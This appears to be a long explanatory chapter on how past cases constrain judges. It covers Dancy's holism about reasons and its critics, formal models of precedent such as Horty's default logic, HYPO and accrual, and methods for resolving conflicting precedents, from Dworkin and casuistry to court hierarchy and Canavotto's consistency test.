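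Stevens also sets a modest standard for constraint, which a precedent meets if it changes the reasons available to a judge, even if the judge reaches the result she would have reached anyway. By that standard, the trust case constrains a judge who disagrees with it, because she can no longer decide for a recipient merely because the recipient was honest. She can still decide for a recipient who also relied on the gift, by citing that reliance. But if the recipient did nothing but act honestly, the judge has no permissible reason left to decide for the recipient, and the beneficiary gets the property back.

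All of these accounts assume that a reason keeps roughly the same weight from case to case, but Rigoni notes that this may be false. The reason a court gives might be the strongest available against the opposing reasons in that case without being the strongest in general. A recipient's reliance might matter a great deal when she had no idea that the property belonged to a trust, and very little when she borrowed against it because she suspected that somebody would soon ask for it back.

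## If reasons change their force from case to case, what can a past case show?

If a recipient borrowed against trust property because she suspected a breach, a judge might even hold her reliance against her. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks the force of reasons can change like this in every part of life. His view, called **holism about reasons**, is that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. If he is right, a judge who learns that reliance protected one recipient does not yet know whether it counts in the next recipient's favor.

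### The borrowed book

Suppose you borrow a book from a friend. Normally, having borrowed it from him is a reason to return it to him. Then you discover that he stole it from a library. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy argued that you now have no reason at all to return the book to your friend, not just a weaker reason than you have to return it to the library. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, reports a similar example. Telling the truth is usually good, but willingly telling a Gestapo agent the correct time would be regrettable.

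A reason that is outweighed usually still leaves you with some obligation. Dancy's critic Brad Hooker (1999) points out in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* that if an emergency makes you break a promise, you were right to break it but still owe the other person an apology. But if a thief lends you a stolen library book, you owe the thief no apology for taking it back to the library.

Dancy also separates reasons from the facts that affect them. If you promised to help your neighbor move house, your promise is a reason to turn up on Saturday, but it would not be one if somebody had forced you to make it. The fact that nobody forced you is not itself a reason to help. Dancy calls it an enabler because it allows the promise to be a reason. If your neighbor has nobody else to help her, your reason becomes stronger, and he calls that fact an intensifier. Other facts weaken or remove a reason.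 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a joke. The fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it if the audience will appreciate it, a stronger reason if the mood is too somber, and perhaps no reason if the remark would also be offensive.

Dancy uses holism to argue for particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on a supply of principles. His main target is the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed several duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people. Ross thought each duty always counts for something, even when another outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, which Dancy wrote, begins the argument with beliefs. A thing's looking red to you is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes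 blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Everyday reasons for action vary too. That an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favor if you want to protest against the law. Nobody can say exactly which reasons are moral, so it would be odd if moral reasons alone followed a different logic. And if moral reasons can vary, people who judge well need not be applying principles like Ross's.

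Dancy accepts that some features may happen to count the same way in every case, but he denies that moral thought depends on them. He also asks how Ross could know that promises always count. Ross believed that a person who sees that a promise matters in one case can come to see that promises matter in every case. Dancy finds nothing in the one case from which she could learn this.

The claim that reasons change their force from case to case goes well beyond the advice that circumstances alter cases, which Chappell's 2005 review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* treats as a platitude. Ross also thought that the right thing to do depends on the details, but he and Dancy disagree about whether a promise must always carry some weight.

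### Writing the exceptions into the principle

The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that reasons could vary as much as Dancy thinks without threatening principles, because a principle can list the conditions under which something counts as a reason. One such principle is that a promise counts in favor of doing what you promised, unless somebody got it from you by force or fraud or the act is itself immoral. Under this principle some promises are reasons and others are not, as a holist would expect. McKeever and Ridge think Kant held a view of this sort. He seems to have believed that making someone happy counts in favor of an act only when the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the moral law.

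Dancy answered that if reasons are free to vary, any principles that happened to fit them would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge responded that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same as being a pleasure without malice, then pleasure varies in value and a one-line principle explains how. This example answers the charge of accident, but it doesn't show that the real list of conditions is short. Dancy points out that whenever a generalist adds a condition, such as the absence of duress, someone can look for a new counterexample.

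He also complains that the finished list is no longer a reason. You help your neighbor move because you promised, and the facts that nobody forced you and that the move is not a burglary are not part of why you help. The list only guarantees that it contains a reason. This seems right about why people act, but that guarantee is much of what a lawyer wants from a principle. Hooker would rather count the conditions as part of the reason, so that your full reason for believing an object is red is that it looks red and conditions are normal. Someone who reasons from past cases can leave this dispute open, because she has to check for force before relying on an earlier case about a promise, whether the absence of force is part of the reason or only enables it.

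Hooker also suspects that many of Dancy's examples describe a reason incompletely. Dancy observed that the absence of other people is sometimes a reason to visit a place and sometimes a reason to stay away. Hooker replies that a secluded spot may offer pleasure and time to think in bright sunshine but be traumatizing at night. The underlying reasons are benefit and harm to the visitor, which count the same way at both times. Courts often cannot use this solution, because judges who agree that fairness always counts still disagree about whether it is fair to make a steamboat company pay for a theft.

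McKeever and Ridge argue that the list of conditions must come to an end. *A defense of a particularist research program* (2009) quotes their claim that moral knowledge itself ensures that a suitable principle is available. They reason that if a person can reliably tell right from wrong in new situations, the features she responds to and the conditions that affect them must be finite and follow a pattern. Critics reply that people know many things without having principles for them, and that even a wise person may fail in circumstances unlike any she has met. The second reply fits judges well, since they often discover a condition on an old ruling only when a case arises that does not meet it.

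### Patty, Gerry and the harvest

Hooker's most practical objection is about trust. Patty and Gerry are farmers, and each asks you to help with the harvest now in return for help with yours next month. If you help one of them and get no help back, you will go bankrupt. Neither the law nor concern for reputation would make them keep their word, so you can rely only on the moral outlook that each sincerely lives by. Gerry thinks, like Ross, that an honest and freely given promise always counts. He would break it only for something like saving a relative's life. Patty is a particularist, and next month she may conclude that her promise counts for nothing. She thinks that any fact can matter, so you cannot list the facts that might persuade her of this, and Hooker would therefore make the deal with Gerry.

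Hooker uses predictability only to choose between views that are otherwise equally plausible. He does not argue that the most predictable people are right, since someone who would never break a promise, whatever the consequences, would be more reliable than Gerry and would sometimes act badly. He also says that some of his best friends think of themselves as particularists and are as dependable as anyone could want. But he trusts them because of how they have behaved, and suggests that they may be following general principles without realizing it. Litigants can likewise read a judge's past decisions, but those decisions help a steamboat company plan only if most reasons keep their force from one passenger to the next.

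Dancy's idea of a **default reason** supplies some of this stability. It also responds to the worry in *Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge 2007) that his holism lets an enormous range of considerations be reasons for action. A default reason counts unless something stops it. Pain is a plausible example, because we need a further explanation when pain is not bad, but not when it is. The color of someone's shoelaces, by contrast, would need special circumstances to count at all. If Patty treats promises as default reasons, you can expect her to turn up unless something unusual happens, which is nearly what you expect of Gerry. The remaining difference is that Gerry can tell you in advance what would count as unusual.

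It is not always clear which reasons are default reasons. If the absence of coercion enables a promise to count as a reason, then promises are not default reasons. If coercion stops a promise from counting, then promises are default reasons and coercion is an exception. Both descriptions fit the same promises, but in a lawsuit the choice between them could affect who has to prove what. On the first description, the person relying on the promise would have to show that the other person made it freely, while on the second, the person who made it would have to show that somebody coerced her.

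### Three rules about a stolen book

John Horty, whose model of precedent ranks reasons, has also worked out a general logic of reasons. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) he treats a reason as the premise of a default rule, which supports its conclusion unless something interferes. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) sets out the basic version, which has three parts:

- W, the facts of the situation;
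- D, a set of default rules of the form X → Y;
- <, an ordering that gives some rules priority over others.

A rule applies when its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of rules already accepted. If two such rules conflict, the one with higher priority prevails. The priorities may be fixed, or further reasons may set them, in which case they depend on the context, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains. Horty also lets one rule remove another from consideration.

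Three rules are enough for the borrowed book:

1. If you borrowed a thing from someone, return it to him.
2. If someone stole a thing from a library, return it to the library.
3. If the lender stole the thing, disregard rule 1.

When the lender is honest, only rule 1 applies, and you return the book to him. When he is a thief, rule 3 removes rule 1, and you return the book to the library under rule 2. Borrowing the book from him is then no reason to return it to him, as Dancy said. If we had instead left out rule 3 and given rule 2 priority over rule 1, the book would still have gone to the library, but borrowing it would have remained a reason to return it to him, though an outweighed one. The same general rules cover the honest lender and the thief, so Horty can accept that reasons vary without accepting Dancy's extreme particularism.

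### What Dancy learns from other cases

Dancy sees a use for earlier cases, and even allows that a person may sometimes need to work from other cases, real or invented, to see the right answer. She can learn from a past case what difference a feature can make, and therefore what to look for, but the case does not prove that the feature must make the same difference again. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy writes that a comparison shows how things "might very well be" in the present case.

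He compares this knowledge to knowing the word "and". The word usually joins things, but competent speakers are not puzzled by "And what do you think you are doing?" They know a range of uses that need not share a core meaning. Someone with moral experience similarly knows a range of differences that cruelty can make, and can recognize a new one. Weinreb made a similar claim that trained lawyers can see a likeness without first having a rule for it.

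Holists and their opponents generally accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so even a holist has to give the same verdict on identical facts. But actual cases are never identical, so we have to decide what to ask of someone who judges two similar cases differently. A generalist may ask her for a principle that separates them, while a particularist may ask only for a reason. Dancy raises the possibility of asking only that she accept that there is some relevant difference, even if she has no idea what it is.

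A court could not work with that last standard, because it would allow a judge to distinguish any precedent. Dancy admits that someone acting in bad faith can always find a difference between her own act and a plain duty, and that it is hard to see how a particularist could stop her from using it. His remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons present and ask whether one's own situation is really so special. This is good advice for an honest person, but a litigant who suspects a judge of bias cannot check how hard the judge looked. In law, unlike in private morality, a higher court can also require a trial judge to give weight to a feature that she thinks deserves none.

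Holism may help to explain how the court in *Adams* could hold the steamboat company liable without overruling *Carpenter*. Perhaps a passenger's dependence on the crew counts against a company only when the company has led the passenger to expect protection, as it does by giving him a door that locks. The lock would then be an enabler. A generalist could write the same condition into a principle, but someone who had read only the inn cases might not think of it, because inn rooms usually have locks.

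### Changing one fact at a time

People often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

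In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan objected that this kind of inference assumes each feature adds the same amount to the moral total, whatever else is present. Suppose two features have the values a and b. If the total is a + b, raising a by one always raises the total by one, so a single pair of cases shows what the change is worth everywhere. If the total is a × b, raising a by one raises the total by b, which is no change when b is zero. Rachels's cases may therefore show only that the difference between killing and letting die has no effect when both men want the boy dead for his money. The difference could still matter in the case of a doctor who may leave one patient untreated to save five others but may not kill him for his organs.

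Kagan's argument does not make him a particularist, since multiplication is as regular as addition. But Dancy makes a related objection to generalists who try to isolate what a feature contributes by imagining that nothing else matters. He compares this to measuring a football player's part in a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

Selim Berker argued in 2007 that this way of thinking creates a problem for particularists. They seem committed to the view that no formula anyone could write down, additive or otherwise, leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Berker asked what it then means to say that a fact "counts in favor" of an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey notes that a particularist could answer by accepting such a formula, but Berker thinks she would then be committed to many principles without exceptions.

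A lawyer can make Rachels's mistake with precedents. Suppose a court holds a steamboat company liable to a passenger robbed behind a locked door, but not to one robbed in an open bunk on the same boat. From these rulings, the lawyer learns that the lock mattered for passengers asleep at night, but not whether it matters for a passenger robbed while he is at dinner.

### Heat and rain

Interactions of this kind are a particular problem for formal models of precedent, because each factor in these models always favors the same side. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes this feature in HYPO, an early program for arguing about trade secrets, and the models in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) still have it. A fortiori reasoning depends on this feature because it assumes that an extra factor on the winner's side never weakens the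 winner's case.

*A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (Henry Prakken, 2005) gives a counterexample that it credits to *Modelling reasoning with precedents in a formal dialogue game* (Prakken and Sartor, 1998). Heat is a reason not to go jogging, and so is rain. But one runner may find heat and rain together less unpleasant than either alone, and another may enjoy the combination so much that it becomes a reason to go.

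Suppose John has not run for three days, which is a reason to run, but the day is hot and he stays in. In the reason model, he has ranked heat above three days without a run. A week later he has again gone three days without running and it is just as hot, but now it is also raining. Heat still counts as a factor for staying in, rain counts as another, and nothing new favors running, so both the reason model and the result model require him to stay in. But John likes warm rain and wants to run. He can do so without thinking his first decision was wrong, because rain on a hot day is no reason for him to stay in.

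Evidence can combine in the same way. Prakken borrows the philosopher John Pollock's example of two witnesses who are more likely to confirm each other's statements when the statements are false. Suppose that if a statement is true, each witness would make it 80 percent of the time, and both would make it 60 percent of the time. If it is false, each would make it 40 percent of the time, always together, because they have agreed on a story. If you have heard only the first witness, her testimony is twice as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. Once the second witness agrees, the ratio falls to 60:40, or 1.5, so the agreement weakens the case for the statement.

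In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) imagine trying to persuade a friend to eat at a restaurant by pointing out that it has a new chef and excellent reviews. If the reviewers praised the old chef, the two facts together are less persuasive than the reviews alone.

### Repairing the models

Writers on argumentation use the term accrual for the combining of several reasons for the same conclusion. Prakken sets three conditions for any account of it:

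- A combination may be weaker than its parts.
- Once a combination applies, its parts no longer count separately. If John decides that heat and rain together are not enough to keep him in, he cannot then stay in because of the rain alone.
- A flawed reason must drop out. If the window is wet only because someone has been cooking, John has no rain to combine with the heat.

One repair is to write a separate rule for every combination, so that heat alone and rain alone favor staying in but heat with rain favors running. The usual trade secrets list has thirteen factors for each side, which would mean 2^13 − 1 = 8,191 combinations per side. Prakken does not consider this a serious problem, since a computer can generate the rules. He worries more about flawed reasons. If one of several witnesses proves unreliable, someone would have to record this separately for every combination that includes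 her.

He therefore proposes to test each reason separately, then weigh the ones that survive together against those on the other side. In *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+*, Prakken (2019) criticized this system because the number of arguments to consider could grow exponentially, and replaced it with one that collects the surviving arguments for a conclusion in a single set.

Prakken and Sartor had suggested presuming that more reasons make a stronger case unless an exception applies. John would then stay in on a hot, wet day unless he had grounds to think that heat and rain interact. This is probably the closest of the repairs to what lawyers do, because they rely on a fortiori arguments until somebody shows why one fails. But neither a rule for each combination nor a procedure for grouping reasons determines how strong a particular combination is. Prakken acknowledges that somebody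 still has to decide this for each one.

In *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) defend the factor model by separating facts from factors. Heat and rain are two facts, but they can produce three factors: hot, wet, and hot-and-wet. If hot-and-wet favors running, John's second day contains a new factor on that side, and his first decision does not bind him. This removes the contradiction, but whoever describes the day must already know that heat and rain interact. It also gives a judge another way to avoid a precedent, by claiming that two familiar facts have combined into a new factor.

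Bench-Capon uses the same approach for facts that trade off against each other. Whether someone who goes abroad has changed residence for tax may depend on how long she has been away and how much of her income she earns there. He replaces these two facts with a single factor, that her foreign income is sufficient given her absence. Suppose one court found that the factor applied after 24 months away with 50 percent of income earned abroad, and another found that it did not apply after 12 months with 40 percent. It must then apply after 30 months with 60 percent, and cannot apply after 6 months with 30 percent. A court could decide either way after 18 months with 60 percent. The method works because a longer absence or a larger foreign income never makes a change of residence less likely, whereas rain makes heat a weaker reason to stay indoors.

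Some features can favor either side, depending on where they fall on a scale. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) gives the example of a company's security measures, which favor the company if they are strong and the defendant if they are poor. The model has a factor for each end and may treat the middle as neutral. This does not help John, because the temperature is the same on both days.

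### How much freedom does holism add?

A generalist who allows exceptions cannot infer that a reason must count in one case because it counted in another. She has to check for exceptions first, and if the list is open, she cannot be sure she has checked them all. Common law judges are in this position whether or not they accept Dancy's holism, because any court may distinguish a precedent by recognizing an exception that nobody had stated before. Holism therefore adds less to their freedom than one might expect.

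If reasons can change their force, a judge can distinguish a precedent without finding a new factor for the side that lost, which Horty's model requires. In Mullins's example, an airline had to carry a passenger's dog because it was an assistance dog. Suppose another passenger brings an assistance dog that belongs to his sister, who is staying at home. Her absence makes the dog no harder to carry and gives the airline no new reason to refuse. But the dog now assists nobody on the flight, so its training no longer gives the passenger a claim, just as a borrower no longer has a reason to return a book to the lender after discovering that the lender stole it.

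A generalist can reach the same result by rewriting the factor as "a dog that assists this passenger". The first court might well have agreed with that wording but had no reason to use it, because the dog's owner was at the gate. Courts rarely mention enablers, just as people rarely mention that nobody forced them to make a promise. A judge who cites a missing enabler may therefore be reading the precedent well, even though that condition does not appear in the earlier judgment.

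A judge who wants to evade the precedent can use the same argument, for example by saying that the first passenger had a claim only because his dog was on a leash. But she then has to explain how the leash affected the reason for the decision, and she can't, because a dog can guide a blind passenger to his seat with or without one. The sister's absence did affect that reason, because the dog's training matters only if the dog is helping someone who needs it.

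## What should decide when precedents point in opposite directions?

The airline passenger with his sister's dog had only one precedent to deal with. Often each side can cite a precedent, as in *Adams*, and a judge who finds one relevant still has to address the other.

Suppose a hotel company runs its own sleeping cars, with a lock on each compartment, and a thief robs a guest in the night. Under the inn cases the company must pay for the loss, but under *Carpenter* it pays only if the guest proves negligence. Both rules, as stated, cover this guest. The judge cannot follow both, so she has to distinguish at least one.

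If the judge can distinguish only one precedent, she follows the other. She might distinguish *Carpenter* because the passenger there slept in an open berth. The company would struggle to distinguish the inn cases on the ground that a train moves, since the *Drew* moved too. If she can distinguish both, neither binds her and she can use them only as analogies.

If a judge can distinguish neither precedent, the two already contradicted each other before the new case arose. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) prove this for the a fortiori constraint in *When Precedents Clash*. Suppose a plaintiff won the first precedent, a defendant won the second, and both bind the new case. The new plaintiff must have every favorable factor that the first plaintiff had, or the first precedent would not bind. The second plaintiff must have had every favorable factor that the new plaintiff has, or the extra factor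 would distinguish the second precedent. So the second plaintiff had every favorable factor that the first one had. By the same reasoning, the second defendant had no favorable factor that the first defendant lacked. The second plaintiff therefore lost with a case at least as strong as the one the first plaintiff won with.

### A third trust dispute

The beneficiary won the first trust case, and a recipient who had relied on the gift won the second. A third recipient, who like the others paid nothing and acted honestly, uses the property as security for a loan. But when the trustee gave her the property, he asked her not to mention the gift to his nieces. The request didn't make her suspicious, though a more careful person would have asked why.

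The facts are {p1, p2, p3, d1, d2, d3}, where p3 is her reason for suspicion and d3 is her reliance. On the ranking of reasons, two opposite decisions contradict each other only if the winning reason in each was also present in the other case. We assume the second court's reason was {d3}.

- The beneficiary can win on {p1, p2, p3}, because the second case contained no p3.
- The recipient can win on {d3}, because the first case contained no d3.

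The judge has to choose her reason carefully. If she decides for the beneficiary on {p1, p2} alone, she contradicts the second decision, and if she decides for the recipient on {d1, d2} alone, she contradicts the first. She can still decide for either party, because no court has compared reliance with a reason for suspicion.

Once a judge has chosen between conflicting precedents, later judges have a good reason to follow her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that equality supports following a precedent when the first court chose between two permissible answers. For example, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the owner. Either rule may be acceptable, but it would be unfair to apply one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. This argument doesn't help the first judge, because she has no earlier choice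 to follow.

### The case that shares the most

One way to choose is to follow the more similar precedent. Kevin Ashley's HYPO, an early program for arguing about trade secrets, compares precedents by the factors they share with the new case. It treats one precedent as closer than another if the first shares every factor the second shares, plus at least one more. A precedent that shares three factors is therefore closer than one that shares two only if the two are among the three.

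HYPO then builds an argument in three steps. First, it cites a close case for one side. Next, for the other side, it points out how that case differs from the current one or cites a counterexample, preferably a closer case with the opposite result. Finally, it generates a reply for the first side.

In the third trust dispute, the precedents initially favor the recipient. The first decision shares {p1, p2, d1, d2} with her case, and the second shares these and d3. But suppose the beneficiary's lawyer finds another decision, in which an honest recipient had reason for suspicion, had not relied on the gift, and lost.

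| Past decision | Winner | Factors shared with the third dispute |
|---|---|---|
| First trust case | Beneficiary | p1, p2, d1, d2 |
| Second trust case | Recipient | p1, p2, d1, d2, d3 |
| The lawyer's new find | Beneficiary | p1, p2, p3, d1, d2 |

The last two decisions each share five factors with the current case, and neither set of shared factors contains the other. HYPO therefore finds a closest case for each side and has no way to rank one above the other.

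The lawyer's discovery should not have made this much difference. The first trust case already required a court to decide against a recipient who had reason for suspicion and had not relied on the gift, so the new decision simply followed from that case. It provides no evidence about whether suspicion outweighs reliance, yet it removes the recipient's advantage because HYPO measures how much two cases overlap, not how much the overlapping facts matter.

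Two lawyers who describe the cases with the same factors will get the same comparison, including the same tie. They may still disagree about whether the trustee's odd request counts as a reason for suspicion. HYPO was a program for producing arguments, and the person reading them made the decision.

### Mrs. McLoughlin at the hospital

Ronald Dworkin thought that a judge faced with conflicting precedents should ask which principle best explains and justifies the earlier decisions together. His main example in *Law's Empire* (1986) is *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. In October 1973 a road accident injured Mrs. McLoughlin's husband and children. She was at home and heard about it roughly two hours later. At the hospital she saw her injured family, learned that her youngest daughter was dead, and suffered severe shock. English courts had already compensated people who suffered shock on seeing a relative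 hurt at the scene, or on arriving there soon afterwards, but they had not yet compensated anyone for shock at what they saw in a hospital.

Dworkin imagines a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability, and gives him six possible readings of the earlier cases:

1. Only physical injury entitles a person to compensation.
2. People may recover for emotional injury suffered at the scene of an accident, but not later.
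3. People may recover when making careless drivers pay would reduce the total cost of accidents or otherwise make the community richer.
4. People may recover for any injury that carelessness directly causes, however unlikely it was.
5. People may recover only for injuries that the careless person could reasonably have foreseen.
6. The fifth reading holds, except where it would impose a ruinous burden out of proportion to the careless person's fault.

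Hercules first asks which readings fit the precedents. The first does not, because courts had compensated people for shock alone. The second matches the results of the shock cases, but he rejects it because it draws a line between the roadside and the hospital that no principle explains. He rejects the third because it describes a policy for making the community richer, and Dworkin thinks judges should enforce rights that people already have. The fourth fits the shock cases but not accident cases in general, where courts had limited liability to foreseeable harm.

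That leaves the last two, which both fit the past decisions well enough, so Hercules has to ask which one shows those decisions in the better light as a matter of political morality. He must consider, for example, whether it is fair to ruin a driver for a moment's inattention, and whether insurance changes the answer. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites the passage as an example of several plausible results fitting precedent, so that a judge has to turn to considerations such as justice and policy.

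The actual judges divided in a similar way. The House of Lords unanimously allowed Mrs. McLoughlin's claim in 1982, but Lord Bridge and Lord Scarman relied on her shock being foreseeable, while Lord Wilberforce wanted further limits, such as a close family tie and nearness to the accident. Sunstein, who prefers judges to avoid high theory, could be content with their agreement on the result, but their disagreement about the reasons mattered to later claimants. After the Hillsborough stadium disaster, relatives who had watched the crush on television or identified bodies afterwards sued for shock. In *Alcock* (1991) the House of Lords applied limits like Wilberforce's and rejected their claims.

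Dworkin's method does more than HYPO can, because it excludes distinctions that have no reason behind them and brings in decisions from other areas of law. In the third trust dispute, two principles fit both earlier cases perfectly. One protects anyone who honestly relied on a gift, while the other protects only people who had no reason to doubt it. Dworkin would have the judge look at related areas of law. Suppose courts have ruled that bank customers need not repay money that the bank credited to them by mistake and that they honestly spent, even when they ought to have noticed the error. The first principle then fits better, unless there is a good reason to treat banks less generously than the beneficiaries of trusts.

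There may well be such a reason, since a bank can check its own payments and a beneficiary usually cannot watch the trustee. Two careful judges could read the same cases and disagree about this. They could also disagree about how much misfit to tolerate for the sake of a fairer principle, and course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include the question of how a judge should balance Dworkin's two tests. Dworkin expected real ties to be very rare in a developed legal system. Even if he was right that each judge will usually find one theory better than its rivals, judges may not all find the same one better. An essay on Dworkin in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association discusses this kind of moral disagreement as a challenge to his view.

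### Between two clear cases

Hospital ethics committees face similar conflicts without binding rulings. In the 1970s Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist and former Jesuit, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked with a US commission on protecting research participants. They noticed that members who disagreed about moral principles often agreed about particular cases. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) they defended a modern form of casuistry, a method theologians once used for problems of conscience. Unlike medieval casuists, who applied religious precepts to particular situations, they gave cases priority over principles.

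A casuist starts from paradigms, cases whose answers hardly anyone doubts. She places the new case between the nearest paradigms on each side and asks which one it is closer to, given its circumstances. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen calls this last step kinetics, because one case gives others a kind of moral movement. He adds that unusual circumstances can turn a marginal case into a new paradigm.

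For the third trust dispute, one paradigm might be a recipient who had no warning at all and would lose her home if she had to return the gift. The opposite paradigm might be a recipient who guessed that the trustee was stealing and spent ten dollars on a picture frame. The real recipient had a faint warning and took out a large loan, so she seems nearer to the first. The reason model doesn't allow this comparison, because it records only that a reason for suspicion was present. The casuist can ask how strong the warning was and how much the recipient would lose.

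The bioethicist John Arras was sympathetic to casuistry, but he thought it had trouble identifying which cases matter. The abstract of *Getting Down to Cases*, his chapter on Jonsen and Toulmin, lists this among casuistry's problems, along with how it deals with indeterminacy and consensus. Take the removal of a feeding tube. Many people accept that doctors may switch off a ventilator keeping a permanently unconscious patient alive if he would not have wanted it. They also accept that nobody may stop feeding a helpless person in their care. A feeding tube is a medical device like the ventilator, but it also delivers food. People who disagree about removing it can accept both paradigms but differ over which one to start from.

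*Narrative and Casuistry*, Miller's comment on Arras, describes a paradigm as a kind of gestalt, a way of seeing a case as a whole. This makes the objection more serious, because a nurse who sees the tube as a meal may hardly notice its resemblance to a ventilator, and a doctor who sees it as a machine may overlook the fact that it delivers food.

A casuist can reply that the nurse should also compare the paradigms with each other. Breathing is as basic a need as eating, so someone who accepts switching off the ventilator cannot object to removing the feeding tube merely because the tube meets a basic need. The nurse would have to find a better reason, perhaps that feeding people expresses care in a way that running a machine does not. This is a good reply because it gives the nurse and the doctor something definite to argue about. But the doctor may find the new reason unconvincing, and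 casuistry has no further step for settling the disagreement.

We should therefore expect casuists to agree about cases close to a paradigm and to disagree more about cases that fall between paradigms. The commission's experience gives some support to the first prediction. But its members also met regularly for years and could persuade one another, which two judges in different cities cannot do.

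### The highest court and the latest date

Courts do not normally use any of these methods when two precedents flatly contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a short example of two trade secret cases. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures, and competitors could have worked out the secret from the product. In the first case, the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, but still won. In the second, the plaintiff had not disclosed the secret and the defendant had used deception, so the plaintiff's position was stronger on every recorded factor that differed, yet the defendant won.

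A third dispute has all four facts, so it is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first case and at least as strong for the defendant as the second. Under the a fortiori constraint, the judge has to decide for both sides.

Under the usual principle, a judge faced with conflicting precedents follows the most recent decision of the highest court. So if an appeal court decided for the first plaintiff and a trial court decided against the second, the third plaintiff wins. Di Florio and colleagues report that courts in the United States follow this principle, and their explanation is that political, economic and social changes may affect how a court regards an old precedent.

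Before applying the principle, the judge excludes decisions that have no authority over her. These are decisions from courts that cannot bind hers, overruled decisions, and decisions made *per incuriam*, or in ignorance of a binding precedent. The English Court of Appeal held in *Young v. Bristol Aeroplane Co.* (1944) that it may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions, but the House of Lords told it in *Cassell v. Broome* that it may not disregard those of a higher court.

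*A Modal Logic* works through an example with six earlier cases, all relevant to a dispute now before the English High Court. Plaintiffs won four of them and defendants two:

- The fifth and sixth come from county courts, which do not bind the High Court.
- The Supreme Court decided the first for the plaintiff but overruled it in the third, where the defendant won.
- The court in the fourth case ignored the Supreme Court's ruling in the third, so its decision is *per incuriam*.
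- The second, which a plaintiff won, comes from a court below the Supreme Court.

The third case therefore prevails and the defendant wins, although a simple count would have favored the plaintiff by four to two.

One removal can undo another. Suppose a court overrules an old precedent, and it later turns out that the court had ignored a binding decision. The overruling then fails and the old precedent binds again. A judge may have to trace a long chain of cases before she knows which ones count, but each step has a definite answer.

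Di Florio and colleagues prove that the principle gives a single answer if some binding precedent remains and the decisions of the highest court involved have a strict order in time. They treat two decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, because the second court could not have read the first court's reasons. If two simultaneous decisions conflict, both results remain possible.

Careful lawyers will almost always agree about dates and the rank of courts, but they may disagree about which earlier cases are relevant. The formal work doesn't help resolve that disagreement, because it takes the list of relevant cases as given. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025) adds each decision's ratio to the model, which had previously recorded only facts and outcomes, but someone still has to work out what the ratio was.

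Rank and date also don't resolve the third trust dispute. Even if the country's highest court decided the second trust case last week, a trial judge may distinguish it because the recipient in that case had no reason for suspicion. The principle is meant to settle which of two binding decisions judges must obey, not which is better, and a bad decision can easily be the more recent one.

### Adding no new contradictions

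A judge may be unable to rank conflicting precedents by court or date, for instance because they all come from courts at her own level. The reason model as Horty first defined it cannot help her. It allows only decisions that leave the case base consistent, and no new decision can remove an existing inconsistency, so it rules out every result.

Horty suggested a weaker requirement, that a court should add no new inconsistencies. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto (2022) proved that under this requirement a court always has at least one permitted decision, no matter how contradictory the precedents are, and never has to decide for both sides at once.

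Her test uses two kinds of past case. A *defeater* is one that went against the proposed decision for a reason that is also present now, even though the reason the judge proposes to rely on was present then too. A *supporter* is one that went the same way as the proposed decision, for a reason that the judge's proposed reason includes, against opposing factors at least as strong as those present now. The judge may make any decision except one that has a defeater and no supporter.

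In Canavotto's example, people who move abroad ask to change their tax residence. Mr. A had a permanent job in the new country but lost because he had spent only one month there. Mrs. B had also spent one month there and had a permanent job, as well as a local bank account, and she won because of the job. The first court ranked a short stay above a job and the second did the opposite, so the record is inconsistent. Then Mr. C applies after one month abroad. He has a job there but still owns a house at home.

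Mr. C must lose. The only fact in his favor is his job, and Mr. A's case is a defeater because a short stay outweighed a job there. Mrs. B's case is not a supporter because she won without a house at home counting against her. Two precedents that contradict each other can therefore together settle a third case.

The test is also practical to run. With the usual list of trade secrets factors, a program that checked every pair of opposing reasons would have to examine about 67 million pairs, as many as there are possible cases. Canavotto's method needs at most one comparison for each past case decided for the other side and two for each past case decided for the same side. With 75 cases on each side, that is at most 225 comparisons.

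When both results are permitted, she suggests that one decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In the trade secrets example, this produces a tie if each court relied on all the facts that favored the winner. A decision for the third plaintiff then has the first case as its supporter and the second as its defeater, and a decision for the defendant has the reverse.

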